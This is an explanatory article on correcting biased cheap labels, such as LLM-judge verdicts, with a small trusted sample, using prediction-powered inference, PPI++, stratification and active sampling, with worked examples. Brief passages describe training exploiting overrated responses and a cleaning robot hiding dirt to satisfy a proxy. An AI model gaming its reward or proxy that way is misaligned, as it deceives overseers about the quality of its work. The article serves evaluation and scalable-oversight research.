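# Correcting cheap, untrusted supervision with a small trusted sample in AI alignment

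## The problem: many cheap labels, few trusted ones

AI developers need judgments about what their systems produce, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a reply to a dangerous request is safe, or which of two summaries is better. Machine-learning researchers call such a judgment a label. Developers use labels to measure a model (evaluation) and to change its behavior (training), and both can require far more labels than experts have time to supply. Many labels therefore come from cheaper sources, including other AI models. These sources make mistakes, and some of the mistakes are biased in one direction. Survey statisticians developed a remedy long before language models existed. They have experts label a small part of the material that already has cheap labels, measure how far off the cheap labels are there, and use that to correct the rest. Researchers in AI alignment, the field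 that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have adopted this remedy for both evaluation and training.

The trusted sample is the small set of items whose labels researchers take as correct. It is also called an anchor, a gold set or a calibration set. A proxy label is a cheap label from a source that may be wrong.

### Why trusted labels are scarce

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two reasons why trusted labels are few. Having people evaluate a system's behavior frequently costs too much, and some behavior, such as summarizing a whole book or writing a long piece of code, is too complex for them to evaluate well.

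Trusted labels are slow and expensive to collect. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied feedback that language models wrote on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Checking the feedback from five models took about 200 person-hours. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a "smaller" contract for commercial training data at about $500,000, with delivery over some six weeks, and expects buyers to throw out much of the early material.

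The difficulty of labeling is a harder problem to solve than its cost. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) consider a model that writes complex software. To label the code as secure or subtly insecure, an expert would have to find flaws that may look unlike any known ones. A larger budget pays for more of the expert's time but does not guarantee that the expert finds the flaw.

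When trusted labels are scarce, developers use proxy labels. One common source is the LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares model outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the practice, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Developers can train on these verdicts as AI preference labels, and Lambert reports that many new teams use them instead of any human data. A weaker model can also label material for a stronger one. Crowdworkers' labels are proxies too when the real standard is an expert's opinion. Even expert labels are "trusted" only by convention, because human annotators favor long answers and answers that flatter their beliefs, and models learn both biases from them.

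### From labels to a trained model

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers like this format because both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one. The label is relative, so if both responses are wrong, it only shows which is less wrong. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one response, but developers usually keep only the choice itself for training.

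A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is typically a language model adapted to output a single number, and developers train it until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. It can then score responses that no annotator has seen. The reward model is itself a proxy, because it reproduces whatever patterns the labels contained. If annotators reliably preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the reward model will give the confident wrong answers higher scores.

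In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle repeats many times, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Because the process searches for high scores, it will find overrated responses as readily as good ones. The method is still called RLHF, though the feedback now often comes from an AI.

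Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. For each pair, it makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO is simpler to run, but the labels now train the model directly, so any correction has to be made in the pairs or the training objective.

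### Random error and bias

Suppose that 30 percent of a model's answers are bad, and a developer uses an LLM judge to estimate that rate. The judge never flags a good answer but misses a third of the bad ones, so on average it flags 20 percent of all answers. With a thousand verdicts, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.5 percentage points to either side of 20. With a million, it extends less than a tenth of a point, but the estimate is still about 10 points too low. Three hundred expert labels would give a wider interval, about five points to either side, but it would be centered near the true rate of 30 percent.

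The million verdicts removed the random error, the luck of which answers happened to come up. They did nothing about the proxy bias, which is the average difference between proxy labels and trusted labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write it out for labels that are either pass or fail. Let *b* be the true share of good answers, *p* the chance that the judge passes a good answer, and *q* the chance that it fails a bad one. Then

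bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*.

The first term is the share of all answers that are bad but pass, and the second is the share that are good but fail. In the example, the bias is ⅓ × 0.3 − 0, or ten percentage points, so the judge passes 80 percent of answers when only 70 percent are good.

A judge's careless mistakes cancel only if the two terms in the formula are equal. A judge that reverses one verdict in ten at random would report a pass rate of 66 percent on the same answers, because there are more good answers to fail than bad ones to pass. The bias also changes with *b*, so the same judge produces different errors for models of different quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a judge that overrates models below 75 percent accuracy and underrates models above it, which makes the gap between a weak and a strong model look smaller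 than it is.

Developers tend to justify their choice of judge by its agreement rate, the share of items on which the proxy and trusted labels match, but a high rate is weak evidence that the judge is unbiased. The judge in the example agrees with the experts on 90 percent of answers and is still ten points off. Dorner and colleagues prove that, except at extreme values of *b*, a judge with agreement rate *r* can have a bias as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. They estimate that agreement alone would have to exceed 99 percent to guarantee a correct ranking, since leading models often differ by a few points at most.

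More accurate labels can also give a worse estimate outside AI. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) estimated voter turnout by race in Florida, guessing race from surnames. The guesses were right 96 percent of the time for the category "other" and only 80 percent of the time for white voters, yet the turnout estimate was off by 1.7 points for "other" and by less than one point for white voters.

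Models used as judges tend to be too lenient. The 14 that Jain and colleagues tested mostly accepted more than 96 percent of valid feedback but typically caught less than 25 percent of invalid feedback. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would be right more than 90 percent of the time. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, found that three of its four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant answers. For one of the three, Fanar, the ratio was as high as twenty to one.

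Could a panel of judges fix this? Only to the extent that the judges err on different items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly the errors of ten judges were correlated and found an average of 0.21. By the usual formula for correlated votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), ten such judges carry about as much independent information as 3.5. Better judges did not help in this respect. Three leading models from different companies were each 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4. (The figure measures how much independent evidence the votes hold. It does not predict how often the majority is right.)

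Shared errors are also hard to detect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a mistake all models make consistently leaves no contradiction to notice. Disagreement among judges is a warning, but agreement can mean that they are all right or that they are all wrong in the same way. Telling these apart requires labels from outside the panel.

### Three uses of a trusted sample

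The most modest use is to correct an estimate. In the running example, experts label 300 answers and find 90 bad ones, but the judge flags only 60. The judge's rate is ten percentage points too low on these answers, so the developer adds ten points to the judge's rate for the whole million. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave this procedure its current name, abbreviated PPI. The correction changes the estimated total but not the individual verdicts, so the developer learns that the judge missed about 100,000 bad answers but not which ones.

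That is not enough for training, where the model learns from individual labels, so the trusted sample has to correct the training signal. Mallen and Belrose took the most direct approach, training a model first on many labels from a weaker model and then on a few correct ones. At some budgets, this mixture worked better than spending everything on either kind of label. Other methods use the trusted sample to adjust the reward model or the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes.

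A trusted sample can also help a developer choose which proxy labels to believe. With 14 judges, Jain and colleagues found that a simple majority caught 19 percent of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 31 percent, but human labels were needed to find that four was the right number. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples per dataset to choose among several voting rules. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, their selector picked the plain majority every time, so they regard it more as a safeguard against a bad rule than as a source of gains. If every judge passes a certain kind of bad answer, no selection of their votes will catch it.

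### Where the idea comes from

In 1938 the statistician Jerzy Neyman described double sampling, in which researchers measure something cheap on a large sample and the expensive thing they care about on a small part of it. In 1943 Bose, quoted by Salerno and colleagues, described a quantity "sometimes difficult or uneconomic to measure directly" and a correlated one that was easier to get. The difference estimator of Cassel and colleagues (1976) averages predictions over the whole population and adds their average error on the small sample. The generalized regression estimator also multiplies the predictions by a fitted coefficient, so that poor predictions count for less.

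Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that these two formulas are the same as PPI and its refinement PPI++. Mozer complains that the newer literature has not fully credited the earlier work. That is a little unfair to Angelopoulos and colleagues, who mentioned the difference estimator by name in their first paper. They added a method that also covers medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with guarantees that hold for any prediction model.

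Research on missing data developed a similar method. If a case had a one-in-five chance of getting a label, the analyst can count it five times, so that it also represents four similar cases that got none. Robins and colleagues (1994) combined this inverse-probability weighting with a prediction for every case. Estimators of this kind are close to the true value in large samples if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. This suits a trusted sample well, because whoever draws the sample sets the probabilities and so knows them.

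Amodei, Olah and colleagues introduced the problem to AI safety in 2016, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described scalable oversight as learning with "limited access to the true objective function". Their example is a robot that cleans an office. The true objective is how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the room for hours, and the proxy is whether any dirt is visible. They proposed combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent use of the proxy, and suggested starting with simple control tasks in which the learner sees its reward in a random 10 percent of episodes. They also hoped that such a robot would not sweep dirt under the rug, since doing so would make visible dirt a less reliable guide to the user's satisfaction, but they reported no experiment on this.

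In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied the statistical correction to the predecessors of today's language models. The proxies were automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a text by how much its wording overlaps with a reference text. Crowdworkers, whose labels are often the proxy in other work, supplied about 10,000 trusted labels on summaries and answers to questions. The correction worked as intended but saved only 7 to 13 percent of the labeling cost.

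Their analysis explains why. The sample efficiency factor, which is how many times more trusted labels one would need to reach the same precision without the proxy, comes to

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ),

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human judgment, and γ is the disagreement among annotators relative to the real differences in quality. With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1 the factor is 1.14, a saving of about 12 percent. Even a perfect metric would only halve the number of labels at γ = 1, and for most of the questions that they put to annotators γ was near that value. Money spent on a better question can therefore do as much as money spent on a better metric. When annotators edited a summary into shape instead of rating it, the variance among them fell by a factor of three, though each judgment then cost about 40 cents instead of 15.

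### What proofs, simulations, tests and training runs can show

Chaganty and colleagues also proved that, given the same metric and the same noise, no unbiased estimator can have a lower worst-case variance than theirs, so the small savings were not due to a poor choice of estimator. The proof assumes that annotators err independently of each other. The value of ρ doesn't follow from the proof, so they had to collect judgments to find it.

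Salerno and colleagues simulated an outcome as the sum of ten variables plus noise, so they knew exactly how strongly it depended on each one. Predictions built from the last nine variables tracked the outcome well, but analyzing those predictions in place of the outcome put its dependence on the first variable near zero. Accurate predictions can therefore mislead when they leave out the variable being studied. How often this happens in practice depends on whether real errors resemble the simulated ones.

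Benchmark tests use real judges and real labels. The researcher collects trusted labels for every item, hides most of them, applies the correction and compares the result with the full set. The results are believable for the task tested but may not carry over to others. Jain and colleagues, for example, examined only feedback on student code and leave other domains to future work.

A training run is the only way to measure how corrected labels affect the model trained on them, but its results are harder to interpret because they depend on the base model, data order and random seed as well as the correction. Mallen and Belrose had to assume prices of a dollar for a correct label and usually ten cents for a weak one. Their weak labels came from a small model, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a tired expert. When a reward model or judge is in the loop, training also changes the answers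 being scored, so a bias measured at the start of the run may be out of date by the end.

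## Mathematical results: how the correction works

### Estimating a share

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers contain a false statement. Let *Y* be the trusted label of an answer, 1 if people flag it and 0 if they do not. The share is the average of *Y* over all the chatbot's answers, written E[*Y*]. An LLM judge gives each answer a proxy label *f*, also 0 or 1. The developer has *N* answers that only the judge has labeled and a trusted sample of *n* other answers that have both labels. Usually *N* is much larger than *n*.

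PPI combines the two groups like this:

PPI estimate = (average of *f* over the *N* answers) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the *n* answers).

The second average is the proxy bias with its sign reversed, so adding it cancels the bias. The proof that the estimate is unbiased takes two lines:

E[first average] = E[*f*]

E[second average] = E[*Y*] − E[*f*]

The right-hand sides add up to E[*Y*]. This holds for a judge of any quality, even one that flags answers at random. Both groups of answers must be random draws from the same population, because otherwise the two E[*f*] terms differ and do not cancel. An unbiased estimate is right on average over many possible samples, but any particular estimate can be off, and the variance measures how far off estimates tend to be.

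The two averages come from separate answers, so their errors are independent and their variances add:

variance = Var(*f*) / *N* + Var(*Y* − *f*) / *n*.

The 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance, if both samples are reasonably large. The average of the trusted labels alone has variance Var(*Y*) / *n*. When *N* is large, the first term nearly vanishes, so PPI gives the narrower interval if *Y* − *f* varies less than *Y* does. The consistency of the judge's errors matters more here than their size. A judge that rates every essay exactly two points too high has a large bias, but *Y* − *f* is the same for every essay, so a few trusted labels would correct the bias completely.

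### An example with 200 trusted labels

A judge flags 12 percent of 10,000 answers. People and the judge both label another 200, with these results:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flag | 22 | 14 | 36 |
| People pass | 3 | 161 | 164 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The judge's labels alone give an estimated rate of 12 percent, with a variance of 0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000 and an interval of about plus or minus 0.6 points. The human labels alone give 36 / 200, or 18 percent, with a variance of 0.18 × 0.82 / 200 and an interval of plus or minus 5.3 points. The judge's interval is narrow, but it lies entirely below the human interval.

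For PPI, *Y* − *f* is 1 on the 14 answers that only people flagged, −1 on the 3 that only the judge flagged, and 0 on the rest. Its average is 11 / 200, or 5.5 points, so the estimate is 12 + 5.5 = 17.5 percent. Its variance is 17 / 200 − 0.055², or about 0.082, a little over half the variance of *Y*, which is 0.148. The variance of the whole estimate is therefore

0.1056 / 10,000 + 0.082 / 200 ≈ 0.00042,

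and the interval is 4.0 points to either side. People alone would have needed about 350 labels to do as well.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 trusted labels. Increasing the number of judge verdicts from 10,000 to 100,000 would narrow the interval by less than a tenth of a point.

### Medians, regressions and the rectifier

Subtracting the proxy's average error corrects an estimated average, but it does not directly correct other quantities a developer may want, such as a median or the effect of one variable on another. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat all of these quantities the same way, as the value θ that minimizes an average loss. The mean minimizes the average squared distance to the labels, the median minimizes the average absolute distance, and regression coefficients minimize the loss used to fit the regression. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), its gradient,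 or slope at θ, averages zero at the right value. Proxy labels change the gradient, so its average reaches zero at a different θ.

The rectifier measures that change. Write *g*(θ, *Y*) for the gradient with the trusted label and *g*(θ, *f*) for the gradient with the proxy. Then

rectifier(θ) = E[*g*(θ, *Y*) − *g*(θ, *f*)].

For the mean, *g*(θ, *Y*) is θ − *Y*, and the rectifier is E[*f* − *Y*], the ordinary proxy bias.

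The paper's first theorem turns this into a confidence set for any such quantity. The method splits a chosen error rate α, such as 5 percent, into two parts, δ and α − δ. For each candidate θ, the trusted sample gives a range that contains the rectifier with probability at least 1 − δ, and the other *N* items give a range that contains the average proxy gradient with probability at least 1 − (α − δ). The confidence set consists of every θ for which a value from the first range and a value from the second can add up to zero. This set contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α.

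The proof uses the fact that, at the true value, the real rectifier and the real average proxy gradient sum to zero. The procedure can therefore discard the true value only if at least one of the two ranges fails to contain the quantity it estimates, and the chance of that is at most δ + (α − δ) = α.

The theorem holds for any proxy accuracy and any label distribution. Besides the convex loss with a zero average gradient, it requires two conditions. First, the trusted and proxy-only items must be independent random draws from one population, unless the analyst knows how the populations differ and can reweight one to match the other. Second, the predictor must be independent of both samples. An off-the-shelf judge with a fixed prompt meets the second condition. A developer who rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with the 200 trusted labels has fitted the judge to them, so the theorem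 no longer applies.

For a median, the gradient depends only on whether a label lies above or below θ, so the rectifier is a difference between two shares. Suppose a model predicts how many minutes an engineer needs to repair each of many programs, and the developer wants the median repair time. The model predicts 30 minutes or less for 62 percent of the programs. In the trusted sample, it predicts 30 minutes or less for 60 percent, but only 45 percent of the repairs actually took 30 minutes or less. Subtracting this 15-point difference from 62 percent gives a corrected share of 47 percent. If the margin of error is five points, this is compatible with 50 percent, so 30 minutes stays in the confidence set for the median. The developer repeats the check for other times.

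In linear regression, the correction comes from a second regression, fitted to the errors. Suppose a judge's scores rise by 0.5 points for every 100 words in an answer. In the trusted sample, the judge's error, *f* − *Y*, rises by 0.3 points per 100 words. The corrected effect of length is therefore 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points per 100 words. The correction can be necessary even if the judge's average error is zero, for instance because it underrates short answers as much as it overrates long ones.

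The same team tested the method on scientific data for which they already had the true labels. In every application, treating the predictions as true produced an interval that missed the right value. The number of labels PPI saved varied widely. It needed 316 trusted labels instead of 799 to detect an association in protein data, but 5,569 instead of 6,653 to detect an effect of income on health insurance.

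Checking every candidate θ is impractical for a regression with more than two or three coefficients. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore minimize a corrected loss directly. It is the proxy loss on the *N* items, plus the trusted loss on the *n* items, minus the proxy loss on those same *n* items. They prove that the minimizer is approximately normally distributed around the true value in large samples, so an ordinary interval around it is enough. (The same corrected loss can also serve to train a model.)

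### When the proxy adds noise

Plain PPI can give a wider interval than the people's labels alone. Suppose the judge in the example had flagged 12 percent of answers at random. Its verdicts would be unrelated to the people's, so the variance of *Y* − *f* would be the sum of the two variances, 0.148 + 0.106. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the interval would be about 7.0 points to either side, compared with 5.3 without the judge.

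PPI++ solves this with a weight, λ, on the proxy:

PPI++ estimate = (average of *Y* over *n*) + λ × (average of *f* over *N* − average of *f* over *n*).

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the trusted labels alone. The bracket averages zero over repeated samples, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. It only affects the variance, which is smallest at

λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*f*)].

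This λ is the slope in a regression of the trusted labels on the proxy labels, divided by 1 + *n*/*N*. In the example, people flagged 22 of the 25 answers that the judge flagged, or 88 percent, and 14 of the 175 that it passed, or 8 percent. The difference is 80 percentage points, so the slope is 0.80. Dividing by 1.02 gives a λ of about 0.78, which means that PPI++ counts each flag from the judge as about 0.78 of a flag. The formula in *PPI++* uses the judge's variance over all 10,200 answers instead of only the 200 that people labeled, which gives 0.81. Either value gives an estimate of 17.6 percent, with an interval of plus or minus 3.9 points. This interval is only slightly narrower than plain PPI's, because the judge is accurate enough that the best weight is close to 1, the weight plain PPI uses.

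The variance is a parabola in λ, so it is equally high at equal distances from the best value. Plain PPI (λ = 1) therefore has higher variance than the trusted labels alone (λ = 0) exactly when the best λ is below one half. If people and the judge flag about equally often and *N* is very large, the best λ is approximately the correlation between their labels. Plain PPI then helps only if that correlation is above about one half, which is a demanding standard for a judge on a subjective task.

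In simulations, Angelopoulos and colleagues made 10,000 proxy labels by adding random noise to the true values. With little noise, PPI++ behaved like plain PPI. When the noise was twice as large as the spread of the true values, its results were close to those from the trusted labels alone. Its advantage over both was largest when the noise equaled the spread. According to the variance formula, plain PPI and the trusted labels alone have the same variance at that point, and the best λ cuts it by about half.

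In large samples, PPI++ is provably at least as precise as using the trusted labels alone. This guarantee may not hold in small samples because the developer has to estimate λ, the weight given to the cheap labels, from the trusted sample, and that estimate is noisy when there are few trusted labels.

*Standard annotation budget*, a tutorial for the software package GLIDE, simulates 2,200 conversations from a process with a hallucination rate of 10 percent and reveals the true labels for 200 of them. The judge's labels give an estimate of 5.5 percent, with an interval from 4.6 to 6.5. The 200 true labels alone give 7.5 percent, with an interval from 3.8 to 11.2. PPI++ gives 8.2 percent, with an interval from 5.4 to 11.1, which is about as precise as an estimate from 328 human labels. This is enough to reject a rate of 5 percent, which the human labels alone could not do. The PPI++ estimate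 is still almost two points too low, because the trusted sample used for the correction happened to contain few hallucinations.

### When the trusted labels also train the proxy

Some developers have no ready-made judge and must train one on their trusted labels. Measuring its bias on the same labels would be a mistake. A judge that had memorized all 200 labels would make no errors on them, so its measured bias would be zero however badly it did on other answers. The developer could train on 100 labels and measure the bias on the other 100, but each step would then have only half the data.

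*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses every trusted label both to train models and to correct their predictions. It divides the trusted sample into *K* parts, typically ten, and trains *K* models, each on all the parts except one. All the models label the *N* other items, and the first term of the estimate is the average of these predictions. For the correction, the one model that did not train on a given trusted item predicts its label. That model trained on neither the trusted item nor the *N* other items, so the expected predictions cancel as in the two-line proof, and the estimate is unbiased.

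The interval is harder to justify because the models share most of their training data, so their errors are no longer independent. Zrnic and Candès prove that the usual normal interval works if training is stable, meaning that as the trusted sample grows, a single model's predictions approach the average prediction of many models trained on fresh samples. That average may itself be badly wrong. They concede that stability is hard to verify for a complex model, and rely on experiments in which the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. To estimate the variance, they retrain the model on random subsets of the labels, 30 times in their simulations. This takes little compute for the decision trees they used but would take a lot for a large language model.

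"Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference" includes a test that estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using satellite images and 319 to 957 trusted labels. Cross-prediction gave narrower confidence intervals than either splitting the labels between training and correction or using the labels without predictions, and the intervals changed less from one random division of the data to the next. The paper also notes that the original comparisons for PPI did not count the labels used to train the predictor. Leaving them out is reasonable for an off-the-shelf judge, but it would overstate the benefit of a judge that the developer had trained for the task.

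Both PPI and cross-prediction are closely related to augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), the missing-data method of Robins and colleagues. In the example, people labeled 200 of 10,200 answers, or one in 51. AIPW averages the judge's verdicts over all 10,200, then adds the judge's errors on the trusted sample, counting each error 51 times. The net 11 missed flags become 561, which is 5.5 percent of 10,200, and the estimate is again 17.5 percent. *PPI++* shows that this is the same as setting λ to 1 / (1 + *n*/*N*), here 0.98. AIPW thus gives the proxy nearly full weight, which is appropriate if *f* is a good estimate of the chance that *Y* is 1. PPI++ does not assume this and rescales the proxy.

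### Choosing items by stratum

So far, the trusted sample has been drawn at random from all the answers. But the judge can score every answer before people see any, and the developer can use those scores to choose which answers people should label. In stratified sampling, the developer sorts the answers into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's average by its share of all the answers.

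The judge's two verdicts can serve as the strata. The judge flags 12 percent of answers and passes 88 percent, so 200 trusted labels split in proportion come to 24 and 176. If people again flag 88 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second, the estimate is 0.12 × 88 + 0.88 × 8 = 17.6 percent, and the interval extends 3.9 points to either side. PPI++ gave the same result. Both methods remove the error caused by chance variation in how many of the judge's flagged answers land in the trusted sample. Stratification does this before people label anything, and PPI++ does it afterwards. Within each stratum, the judge's labels are all the same, so a correction based on them can't reduce the error further.

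A judge that gives finer scores leaves some variation within each stratum. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies PPI++ within each stratum, with a separate λ for each. It proves that when labels are split in proportion to stratum size, the variance in large samples is never higher than for ordinary PPI++. The variances are equal only if all strata have the same average trusted label and the same average proxy label. On a set of 2,727 machine-written summaries, a version that also gave more labels to strata where the judge was less certain achieved about the same precision with 300 human ratings as 600 ratings gave without a judge.

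Their comparison omits an obvious alternative, stratifying by the judge's score and then averaging the human labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against cited evidence. They hid the human labels, revealed about a quarter of them, and measured the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the result with all labels. Without strata based on the judge's scores, this error was 7 to 62 percent higher on the preference data and nearly three times as high for one of the 19 systems.

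With ten strata in place, even the best possible linear PPI-style correction, calculated with all the hidden labels, would have lowered the error by only 1 to 5 percent more. A developer cannot know that correction in advance, and when Liu and colleagues fitted a separate weight in each stratum from the revealed preference labels, the error rose by 3 to 9 percent. The stratified average is therefore a good default for anyone who has not yet collected the trusted sample. PPI++ remains useful when the labels already exist and came from a simple random sample. Ten strata can be too many for a small labeling budget. One dataset had four task groups, so using ten strata per group made 40 in total, and 30 of them got only two labels each when the budget was 100 labels. Five strata per group worked better.

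The stratified average has the lowest variance when trusted labels are divided among strata in proportion to each stratum's size times the standard deviation of its trusted labels, rather than size alone. In the 200-answer example, this rule would move four labels from the passed answers to the flagged ones and lower the variance by less than half a percent. It helps more when the trusted labels in some strata are all the same, because extra labels there don't lower the variance.

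The developer must guess these standard deviations beforehand, for example from the judge's confidence. Liu and colleagues found that this lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to half, but raised it by as much as 72 percent for others. In the worst case, the judge gave the answers in its top stratum a probability near 1 of being supported by their evidence, and the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to five. People judged only 77 percent of those answers to be supported. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests.

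The developer can replace the guess with evidence from a pilot, using about a fifth of the labels to see where people's labels differ from the judge's and then assigning the rest accordingly. But a few pilot labels may match the judge's by luck. The stratum then seems to need few further labels and gets few, so the chance agreement is not averaged out. In these tests the resulting bias reached 1.8 percentage points. A compromise between the pilot's allocation and the judge's lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems compared with the judge's allocation alone, but its nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. On the preference data, it helped in one of eight cases.

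### Choosing items one by one

Active sampling gives each item its own probability of getting a trusted label. The estimate has the same form as AIPW, but its weights differ between items, and it is unbiased as long as no probability is zero. Its variance is lowest when the probability is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on that kind of item, so people should mostly label items the judge is likely to get wrong.

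Problems arise when the judge is confident but wrong. If such an error has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being labeled, it counts a hundred times when people do label it, which moves an estimate based on 10,000 answers by a full percentage point. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, demonstrate this with survey data on a presidential candidate's approval. They trained the predictor on a small dataset, so its confidence was unreliable, and active sampling did worse than choosing people at random. To fix this, they move the labeling chances part of the way back toward equal ones, by an amount that depends on how well the confidence scores predict the errors. If that amount is estimated well, the result in large samples is never worse than either extreme. In case it is estimated poorly, they add a safeguard that assumes the error estimates are off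 by a set margin. On the survey data, the compromise did better than both active sampling and random sampling.

Whether the robust method is worth using depends on the alternative. With about 250 labels per system, Liu and colleagues found that an adaptation of it had a lower error than a version that gave every item an equal chance of being labeled for 18 of the 19 systems. It beat the simple stratified average for only four systems, while an earlier form of active sampling did so for seven. The robust method also controls only the expected number of labels, and it went over budget in about 48 percent of runs in the main tests.

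Other recent work tries to make the choice of which items to label less fragile or to account for costs. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn a rule under which an item's chance of getting a trusted label changes smoothly with the judge's uncertainty. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes two methods from 2025. One optimizes the ratio of trusted to proxy labels instead of fixing the number of trusted ones, and the other asks a language model to state its confidence and samples accordingly. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider several predictors that differ in price and accuracy. Their method decides which of them should label each item and how likely the item is to get a trusted label, within one budget.

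Developers often want a ranking of systems more than separate estimates, and choosing items to label in a way that improves one can make the other worse. The ranking's accuracy depends on the errors in the estimated differences between systems. In tests by Liu and colleagues, allocating labels by the judge's confidence gave more accurate estimates for most of the 19 systems than allocating them by stratum size. But with 100 labels per system, allocating by confidence produced the wrong winner in 14.2 percent of runs, compared with 10.1 percent when allocating by stratum size.

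## Mathematical results: how many trusted labels are enough

In the 200-answer example, PPI++ with the judge's 10,000 extra verdicts makes the 200 trusted labels about as informative as 374 trusted labels without a judge. Ten million verdicts would raise that to 380, and adding more would not raise it further.

### The ceiling on savings

To see why, split the trusted label *Y* into two parts: what a straight-line prediction from the proxy label *f* gives, and whatever remains. If ρ is the correlation between *Y* and *f*, the first part has variance ρ²Var(*Y*) and the remainder has variance (1 − ρ²)Var(*Y*). Every item with a proxy label helps to estimate the average of the first part. Only the *n* items with a trusted label reveal anything about the remainder. With the best λ, the variance of PPI++ is therefore

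variance = ρ²Var(*Y*) / (*N* + *n*) + (1 − ρ²)Var(*Y*) / *n*.

The trusted labels alone have variance Var(*Y*) / *n*. Dividing this by the line above gives the sample efficiency factor:

factor = 1 / (1 − ρ² × *N* / (*N* + *n*)).

More proxy labels bring *N* / (*N* + *n*) closer to 1 but never above it, so the factor cannot exceed 1 / (1 − ρ²). In the example, ρ² is 0.47 and the limit is 1.90. Ten proxy labels per trusted label give a factor of 1.76, and fifty give 1.87. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) simulated a study with 50 trusted labels and found that the gains leveled off at about 10 to 20 proxy labels per trusted label.

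Because the ceiling depends on ρ², even a fairly high correlation can help little. The ceiling is 1.33 for a correlation of 0.5, 1.96 for 0.7, and 5.3 for 0.9.

A shortage of proxy labels can also limit the savings. Chen and colleagues planned to compare how common two types of pancreas cell are. Without predictions, the comparison would have needed 785 expert labels. Their best model's predictions had a ρ² of 0.98 with the expert labels, which suggests that about 16 labels would be enough. But the plan included only 500 unlabeled cells, so it still required 306 expert labels.

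Dorner and colleagues prove that when both labels are pass or fail, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. They use the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator, given the information in the data. The three unknowns are those in the bias formula: the share of good answers, *b*, and the judge's chances of passing a good answer, *p*, and failing a bad one, *q*. An item with both labels carries information about all three, but an item with only a proxy label carries information only about the judge's overall pass rate, *bp* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*). Many values of *b* fit the same pass rate, however precisely the developer knows it. When Dorner and colleagues add up the information from both kinds of item, the resulting bound for *b* equals the variance of PPI++ with the best λ.

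Chaganty and colleagues proved optimality only in the worst case, whereas this result holds for every combination of *b*, *p* and *q*. But it assumes that the trusted sample is a simple random sample and that the estimator uses only the two labels, not the content of the prompts and answers.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Developers most want help evaluating a new model, which may well be better than any judge they have. Dorner and colleagues represent this case by assuming that the judge's agreement rate is at least one half but no higher than *b*, the evaluated model's score. For yes-or-no questions, the agreement rate is the judge's accuracy, so the upper limit means the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. They prove that ρ² is then at most one half, which limits the factor to two.

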